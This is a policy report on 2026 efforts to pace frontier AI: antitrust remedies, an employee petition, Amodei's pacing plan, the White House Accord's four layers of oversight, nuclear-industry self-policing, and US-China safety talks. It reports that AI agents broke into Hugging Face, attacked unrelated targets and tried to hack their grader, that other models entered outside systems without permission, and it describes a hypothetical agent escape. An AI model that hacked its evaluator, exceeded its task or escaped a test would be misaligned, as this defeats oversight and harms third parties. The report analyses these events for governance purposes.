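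In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw some value in guidance. The article quotes only seven unnamed experts, so it is more useful for its arguments than as a poll.

One expert warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought *Professional Engineers* might not allow agencies to weigh safety against harm to competition. That expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can change guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. A third said the best policy would be to regulate AI directly, because the major developers had shown that their incentives don't keep the public safe.

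Guidance, which the experts prefer, helps companies predict what the federal agencies will do, but it doesn't bind subscribers or state attorneys general. The four plaintiffs in *Buist* could still have sued in September even if the agencies had published perfect guidelines in August. A judge might have found the guidelines persuasive, but the companies would already have been in court.

### Comparing the remedies

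| Remedy | Could it cover a slowdown? | Would it protect labs from private lawsuits? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Only if the Justice Department agrees not to challenge it | No | A request to the department |
| Research-venture statute | No, unless Congress amends it | Partly, by reducing damages | A formal venture that notifies the government |
| Exemption like the one for cybersecurity | Yes, under the bill introduced in July 2026 | Yes, if the labs prove good faith | A new law |
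| Government mandate | Yes | Yes, for what the law requires | A new law |

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge it. The department can still sue after a favorable letter, but it is much less likely to. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it quickly approved joint efforts to supply medicine and protective equipment, according to ProMarket, a publication on competition policy. But these reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent threat, according to Just Security. Labs could avoid some of this delay by seeking approval once for a permanent warning system instead of for each warning.

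The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research by requiring courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason. A venture that has notified the government can also limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, which would reduce the damages in the subscription example from $360 million to $120 million. The act suits a planned programme of shared tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary, reviewable restrictions when labs discover a specific danger.

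Cybersecurity offers a precedent for an exemption. In April 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Many companies remained nervous, and 20 months later Congress wrote the protection into law. The law mainly covers ordinary cybersecurity, so a lab can't safely rely on it to share evidence that a model deceives its testers.

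On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar bill for AI with two members of the House. It covers six kinds of risk, including weapons, theft by hostile states, loss of human control and dangerous self-improvement. It would let labs share information, help each other and coordinate delays in developing or releasing models. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage of that year's negotiations, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

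The Schiff-Banks bill would protect a company only if it proved that it acted in good faith and solely to reduce a covered risk. The company would also have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risks worse. A lab that is three months behind its competitors has a commercial interest in a pause, so it might struggle to prove that safety was its only purpose. The sole-purpose requirement would make abuse harder, but it could also leave honest labs unsure whether they were protected.

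If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a certain danger threshold, the labs wouldn't need an agreement with each other to do so. Companies aren't conspiring when they all obey the same law. Felstead calls such a law the cleanest solution, though an unlikely one in the near term. It would also reduce the risk that labs choose a pace that suits themselves, because officials would choose it. The labs would still lobby over the threshold, and they may legally do that together.

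An informal request from the White House wouldn't have the same effect. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse price-fixing by saying that government officials had known about it and gone along with it. The administration asked labs to hold back models several times in 2026, and a lab that agreed with its rivals on how to respond might have had no protection from antitrust law. An exemption from Congress also wouldn't stop the European Commission from investigating a slowdown that affected European customers.

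With a mandate, AI companies would still need some safety agreements, because no legislature can anticipate each new jailbreak or failed safeguard. Congress could set any limits on the speed of development and exempt only the exchange of warnings and test methods from antitrust law. This would protect the contact between companies that is least useful to a cartel, while requiring them to persuade the government before slowing down together.

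## The 2026 pacing proposals and the White House Accord

Congress passed no such mandate in 2026, and the American labs made promises instead. Their employees signed a petition in July, Amodei published a plan in September, and six companies signed a pact with President Trump later that month.

### The July petition

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It received 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total later reached 1,386. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

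The petition said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. It didn't ask any company to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why so many people signed, since someone can want the ability to slow AI development without thinking it is time to do so. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of superintelligent AI, called the statement decent but said it played down the danger.

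Support varied a lot between companies. Mowshowitz reproduces a count from the day of publication that uses LinkedIn's figures for company size.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Staff at Musk's xAI were notably absent from the signatories. Many signatories were senior, and the headcounts include salespeople and office staff, so the percentages understate support among the people whose views matter most.

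OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios reported. The companies' support makes the petition weaker evidence of an employee revolt and better evidence of what the employers would accept.

The signatories turned to the government because no lab could prove to the others that it was slowing down. Nolan reports that they wanted a neutral party to verify the slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

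### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

On 12 September Amodei went further than the petition in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that labs should slow the improvement of their models now and gives two reasons.

One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Amodei wrote that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

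The other is the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents worked as a swarm, attacking targets unrelated to their task, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

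This forecast is a guess. The British test of GPT-6.2 Astra in December supports its claim about capability. The test doesn't show that a swarm would attack anyone without being told to, since the testers told the model to break in.

The break-in also showed that a lab may know little about its own agents. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing.

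Amodei says he saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of the day were too weak to deceive or scheme in ways worth studying. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, so he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

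### The three steps

For Amodei, pacing also includes having outsiders confirm that companies took enough time to make each model safe. His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in order.

| Step | What companies can do alone | What needs government |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators in every lab | Invite evaluators in | Requiring it of labs that refuse |
| Coordination among companies in democracies | Discuss safety standards | Permission for limits on speed, and a law to bind everyone |
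| Global coordination | Very little | Negotiating with China and verifying the result |

The evaluators would check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge whether its models are aligned. They would also look at how the lab trains its models, which testers can't see if they get only the finished model. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of the other labs.

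For companies in democracies, Amodei wanted common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Companies can fairly easily agree on standards without breaking the law, but limits on speed are the kind of agreement that antitrust law treats most harshly. The step with China depends on governments because a company can't make promises for its country, and only a government can offer to restrain all of its labs in return.

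Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with the essay within days, which was enough to bring the antitrust suit.

In November Amodei followed this essay with an outline of a law that would make the evaluators compulsory. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law.

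### Does pacing entrench the leader?

Karpf argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, because the government would make rivals adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He also doubts that Amodei's worry outweighs his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic is still preparing to sell shares to the public. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI said it would delay its own share sale until it could make safety decisions confidently.

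Whether pacing protects a leader depends on how the limit works. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another. If a law delays both by six months, the leader is still three months ahead afterward. If the law forbids anyone to go beyond the leader's current level for six months, the follower reaches that level after three months and the lead disappears. A ceiling on capability therefore hurts the leader most. Karpf's objection applies much more strongly to an equal delay than to a ceiling.

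He also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they hinder it. Its decision in February to drop its general promise to pause supports this prediction. The training delay Anthropic announced in November is evidence against the prediction, although the company could easily end a voluntary delay.

### Does it help China?

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the online magazine UnHerd, Elliot Leavy (2026) argues against slowing down. He says a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and he thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Tests before release and an owner who can recall a faulty model don't fit open weights, where China already leads. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months.

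Amodei's reply, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. The main one is to restrict sales of advanced chips, and Amodei supports three bills on the subject. A six-week delay by every American lab would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the 6-to-12-month lead he estimates, so the United States could accept one such delay but not one every few months.

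The reply is weaker on open weights. Chip controls don't affect models that people have already downloaded, and if American law made open releases harder, more developers abroad would probably build on Chinese models. But a model can be popular without being at the frontier, so a law could exempt models well below it and apply strict tests only to the few open models that could do great damage. American companies could then still compete with Qwen for most users.

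### Should companies police themselves?

Karpf's strongest argument is that evaluators need government backing. Amodei models them on bank supervisors, who work inside banks only because the government requires it, and heavy fines back them up. Karpf expects that evaluators without this backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

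Pay is part of the problem. Karpf says he often sees entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will most likely come from investors and donors who have a stake in the lab. Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the nonprofit Amodei names as an example, has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

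These are good objections to voluntary evaluators, but they support Amodei's proposed law. Karpf says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, which isn't quite fair, since Amodei asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory. Until a legislature acts, though, his plan amounts to self-regulation. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already do more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Officials could do this under existing law if they were willing to use it.

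### How the Accord came about

Trump had little interest in a law. On the morning of 29 September he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and a few hours later he announced a voluntary agreement. The text is titled *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, but the White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI.

The idea for the accord came from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had talked with the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. Administration officials helped with the text, but Meta, one of the companies to be bound by the accord, wrote the first version, which gave it more influence than DuPont ever had over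 the Montreal Protocol.

Trump signed the accord with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. No start-up or Chinese developer signed either.

Still, the Accord includes both Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and xAI, which has never joined the Frontier Model Forum. They may have accepted it so readily because it required less. Microsoft and Amazon accepted the EU code in full, so a dislike of safety rules is unlikely to explain their absence from the Accord.

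### Four layers of control

The terms fit on one page. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers that each company has to set up:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
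2. An internal team with the power to check that these controls work and to get problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that someone acts on them.

The wording on hacking responds to recent events. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had by then reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

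The Accord's oversight system is roughly the one a large company uses for its accounts: internal controls, internal auditors, outside auditors and an audit committee. But outside accountants apply published accounting rules, and the law requires listed companies to publish the result. Under the Accord, each company designs its own controls, and the auditor judges whether they are "operating as intended", not whether they are strict enough. The reports go to the company's own board.

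A board committee also has less power at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and directors who displease him may not keep their seats. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI evidently had people who could see the problem, but it needed someone who could make the executives listen, which the second and fourth layers are supposed to provide.

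The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices. These meetings are the Accord's most direct contribution to safety cooperation because they bring xAI into regular talks with labs it had mostly avoided.

### No penalty and no enforcer

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies' promises to consumers.

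Critics found the wording vague. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to relying so heavily on self-policing when the hacking incidents could get worse as models improve. His colleague Shri Narayanan was less worried and thought the Accord left companies room to innovate in safety as well as capability. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

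The companies do face some legal pressure. OpenAI is the defendant in a California class action over the Hugging Face break-in. State law may add to the pressure, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. If a company wrote the Accord's four layers into its framework, its moral promise would become legally binding, at least in California, so its lawyers have a reason to leave them out.

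None of this limits speed, so in Gan's race model the labs go on racing as before.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The Accord originally had no timetable. In October, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. On 3 December, the task force agreed on dates with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

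| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | A safety-monitoring team inside the company |
| End of December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | A public timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Minimum standards, set by the company itself, for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | A board committee meeting on compliance, as an aim only |

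Outsiders can check whether companies meet the deadlines, and a company that has no auditor on 1 January will have to explain why. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement.

There is no deadline for completing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, meet every later deadline and never complete an audit. The standards due in January are internal, so they can differ across the six companies. The companies also promised only to aim for the board meeting.

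Andrew Ferguson, the trade commission's chair, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the meeting. He had been suspicious of the labs' request for an antitrust exemption, so his presence may reassure them a little about meeting with each other, though it gives them no legal protection.

### The commitments of 2023

The White House had tried this before, in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to have outside experts test models before release, protect model weights, share information about risks with each other and governments, and report publicly on what their models could do.

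The Accord is stronger on supervision inside companies than the 2023 commitments, which mostly concerned testing before a release. It asks for continuing audits and involves the board. It is weaker on openness because it doesn't ask companies to publish anything.

The earlier promises had a mixed record. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies that had made them on how well their public disclosures showed they were keeping them. The average score was about half of the available points overall, and only 17% for protecting model weights. Companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security. But a promise that nobody can check does little to help a rival decide whether to keep its own, and so far nobody can check whether companies are keeping to the Accord either.

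### What the companies did next

The labs have made more progress on embedded evaluators than on anything else in Amodei's plan. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

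In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Six evaluators are not many for a company of Anthropic's size, about one for every 900 employees by the July headcount. METR can also only report what it finds, whereas bank examiners work for a government that can order changes.

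METR now works inside two labs that are close rivals, which could matter for cooperation. Neither lab would show its training runs to the other, but both can read what METR publishes. If METR reported that one of them was breaking its commitments, the other would find out much sooner than from a product launch. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can restrain each other because they get this kind of early warning. Redactions, delays, or a scope that left out the work a rival cares about would weaken the effect.

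Companies have also slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused training for a time after the break-in, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model".

Anthropic's delay is the most definite. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait at least six weeks, until January, before starting the main training of its next model, and would use the time to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects continue. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which is directly relevant to his worry about self-improvement.

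The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. The figure is plausible, since other labs would carry on and Anthropic could do useful research in the meantime. It suggests that one company can do little to slow the frontier by itself. However, the estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, so it leaves out any benefit from six weeks of security and alignment work at a leading lab.

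### The nuclear industry's self-policing

American nuclear power is the best-known example of an industry policing itself with some success. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and all of them joined.

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other utilities, watches the operators work for about two weeks, and INPO then rates the plant. Once a year it has shown each company's ratings to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know how it was rated.

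A poor rating also raises a plant's insurance premiums. The utilities own a mutual insurance company that requires INPO membership and charges better-rated plants less. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up this system by keeping its own inspectors at every plant, and it can shut a plant down.

| | INPO | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | A team that includes staff from other utilities | An auditor the company hires |
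| Who sees the result | Every utility's chief executive | The company's own board committee |
| What a bad result costs | Higher premiums and embarrassment | Nothing the Accord specifies |
| Who can order a shutdown | The NRC | Nobody |

The regulator mattered most when a company ignored INPO. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and the plant's owner did little in response. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's directors, and the top executives had left within about a year.

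Nuclear plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after 1979, but the NRC also made its rules tougher in that time, so the drop wasn't all due to INPO. Both organizations also missed a large hole in the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the metal.

INPO keeps its reports secret, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold some of them from the public. Secrecy makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, though outsiders have to trust that someone is acting on the reports. This is a reasonable trade when a regulator can see them, but under the Accord the public would have to trust the companies alone.

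The utilities also hardly competed with each other, an advantage AI labs lack. Each sold electricity in its own territory at prices set by a state commission. An engineer who learned how another utility trained its plant operators couldn't use that knowledge to take its customers. But an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things worth billions of dollars. Labs therefore need inspectors from outside the industry, who are scarcer and know less about the work.

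Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power for every utility. AI labs are only partly in this position. Amodei wants every lab to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it, and a catastrophe would probably bring harsh rules for everyone. But a smaller accident may send one lab's customers to its rivals, which could not happen to a utility whose customers had no other supplier.

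INPO survived when competition came to wholesale electricity in much of the country from the late 1990s, but by then the utilities had been inspecting each other for almost 20 years. Labs could copy some of the system while competing. For example, if the auditors hired under the Accord used a common scale, they could show all six chief executives each other's ratings. Creating a regulator with the power to stop a training run would require an act of Congress.

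## Talks between the United States and China on AI safety

An act of Congress can't bind Chinese developers, so a limit on both countries' labs would need an agreement between the two governments. Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed to keep nuclear weapons under human control, to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They haven't agreed on any limit on frontier AI or on how to verify one.

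### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Officials from the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reports that both sides called the meeting "constructive". Neither side announced a concrete agreement. That August, a Chinese press release pointed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. No second round had taken place when President Biden left office.

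In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the deal as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The leaders' published wording was narrower and would let AI analyse radar data or recommend a target, as long as a person made the final decision. Neither side can check that the other is keeping this promise, but both gave up little by making it, because neither leader wanted to hand the decision to a machine.

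President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Four days after he left, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The talks began in New York that September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

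Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published nearly matching accounts of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House as saying that the countries had "established" a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence", with the next exchange "by November 2026". In China's list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both accounts include a communication channel for AI incidents.

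The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's text uses "AI" throughout. The name hardly matters, but the difference is a reason not to rely on one government's account of what both agreed to.

Neither text defines an incident. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). It is also unclear whether the November round took place.

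Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The Chinese-language version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither version of China's account mentions military decisions.

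| Point | Public source |
|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Both governments' written accounts |
| Government talks on AI, May 2026 | A Chinese spokesperson at a press briefing |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments' written accounts |
| Keeping AI under human control, November 2026 | China's written account, as something Xi said |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI, November 2026 | Bessent, on television |

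The military point would matter most if it held, because it covers far more than nuclear weapons. It is also the vaguest, because a commander is "involved" in the decision whether they approve a list of 1,000 targets chosen by a computer or study each target for an hour.

### China's rules at home

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the Chinese public. The developer of a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

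A technical standard from 2024 explains what the regulator expects. It lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with political content such as calls to overthrow the state, followed by discrimination, commercial violations and harm to people's rights. A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions that cover these risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless questions.

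These rules give officials more power over a release than any American federal law does. But they mostly address different harms, and they exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese lab could therefore lose control of an internal model without breaking the rules. The EU's AI Act may have a similar gap.

China deals with catastrophic risks mostly through guidance. A government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and AI that helps people make weapons, but sets no penalties. Bucknall and colleagues also cite voluntary safety commitments that 17 companies signed in 2024 under an industry ministry think tank. These commitments resemble the promises that American labs made to the White House, so each country relies mainly on voluntary promises from companies to address the dangers that most worry the other.

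### Chips and distillation

The two governments are competing to lead in AI even as they talk about safety. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Bucknall and colleagues note that it designed the controls explicitly to protect its advantage in AI. Its policy has since wavered. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. By the time of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had introduced new curbs on AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

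Xi's main requests in September included looser chip controls, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The controls may give American labs time to be careful, but they also make it easier for Chinese officials to see any American safety proposal as another way to keep China behind. Chinese commentators predict that more curbs will only push their companies towards self-sufficiency (Asia Times, 2026).

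The two governments also argue over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September, 12 days before the New York meeting, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models this way. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless".

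Part of the dispute is about whether distillation is wrong. It is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials, in talks that July, had defended it as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

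If the American official is right, the usual argument against regulating American labs is weaker, because Chinese labs would have less to learn from if American ones slowed down. The follower in Gan's model takes longer to catch up for the same reason. Anyone who says both that China copies American models and that it would race ahead during an American pause needs to explain where its progress would come from.

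Each side also suspects that warnings about AI are meant to help the other. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump called existential fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help the United States.

The way the talks are organised makes it hard to separate safety from these quarrels. China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with narrow technical risks and discussing export controls separately. The trade setting at least brings in senior officials who already meet regularly, but a tariff dispute could end the safety talks too. In July 2024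 China suspended nuclear arms control talks over an unrelated issue, American weapons sales to Taiwan.

### What rivals can safely study together

Scientists in the two countries cooperate far more than their governments do. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. China has been the United States' most frequent foreign partner in AI safety research since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

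Bucknall and colleagues ask which safety research rival states could do together without hurting themselves. They consider four risks:

1. The work could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it safer, but also makes it more useful.
2. It could help the rival catch up.
3. It could reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a country's power grid.
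4. It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

They then apply these risks to four areas of research.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely in most cases | Unlikely in most cases | Possible if inspectors see hardware or security | Possible through a back door |
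| Shared protocols | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Avoidable by choice of topic | Little, though states may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible | Possible, but hard to hide | Possible if it builds on national systems | Considerable, since computers have many uses |
| Tests of models | Only indirectly | Possible through techniques for drawing out abilities | Likely for hacking or weapons | Depends on how much access testers get |

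Verification methods and protocols are the best-suited areas for the United States and China to cooperate on. A method for proving how much computing a training run used confirms something the model's developer already knows, so it doesn't show anyone how to build a better model. The method's creators can publish the code and pay outsiders who find hidden flaws, which makes a back door harder to keep secret. Protocols are written procedures, such as a common way to report incidents or to decide when a model is too dangerous, and they mostly organize existing knowledge.

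Sharing tests of models is riskier because the best way to measure an ability is often also a way to improve it. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. The risk depends on what is being tested. The United States could work with China to study how often models invent facts, but sharing its methods for measuring how well they hack would reveal much more.

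The analysis relies on the researchers' judgement and doesn't try to measure the benefits of cooperation. This matters for protocols, which are safe partly because they require so little of anyone, and so may also achieve little. Verification looks more worthwhile, because rivals can't agree on limits without it and each side will trust a method more if it helped to build it. The analysis gives an example of a safe exchange from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. Those early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the bomb worked, but AI safeguards are often harder to separate from the model they protect.

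### What an incident notice would contain

The incident channel is a shared protocol, so it belongs to the safer kind of cooperation. The two governments still have much to settle, as a hypothetical case shows. An American lab discovers that its agents have escaped from a test and broken into a Chinese cloud company, whose engineers see an attack coming from American computers. One Chinese expert, quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China, warns that people could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A notice sent through the channel should prevent this mistake.

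| What the notice needs | What the American side would withhold |
|---|---|
| When the attack began and whether it continues | Anything learned by spying on Chinese networks |
| The internet addresses and accounts the agents are using | The lab's full logs, which reveal how its systems work |
| Which kinds of software the agents broke into | Details of any flaw that American companies haven't yet fixed |
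| What kind of AI system it was, and what task it had | The model's weights, training methods and complete test results |
| A statement that nobody ordered the attack | The names of staff and any legal advice |
| An official who can answer questions at any hour | Nothing |

The software flaw is the hardest item to share, because China can't fully protect the cloud company without knowing how the agents got in, but the same knowledge would let Chinese hackers attack American companies. The United States could describe a temporary defence first and the flaw itself once a fix is available. China also wouldn't want to reveal some secrets, such as every computer the agents reached or how its defenders noticed them.

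China would also wonder whether to believe the notice, since a government that had ordered an attack might call it an accident. The list of addresses makes the notice much more credible than one with no useful details, because it lets China block the agents immediately, which an attacker would rarely want.

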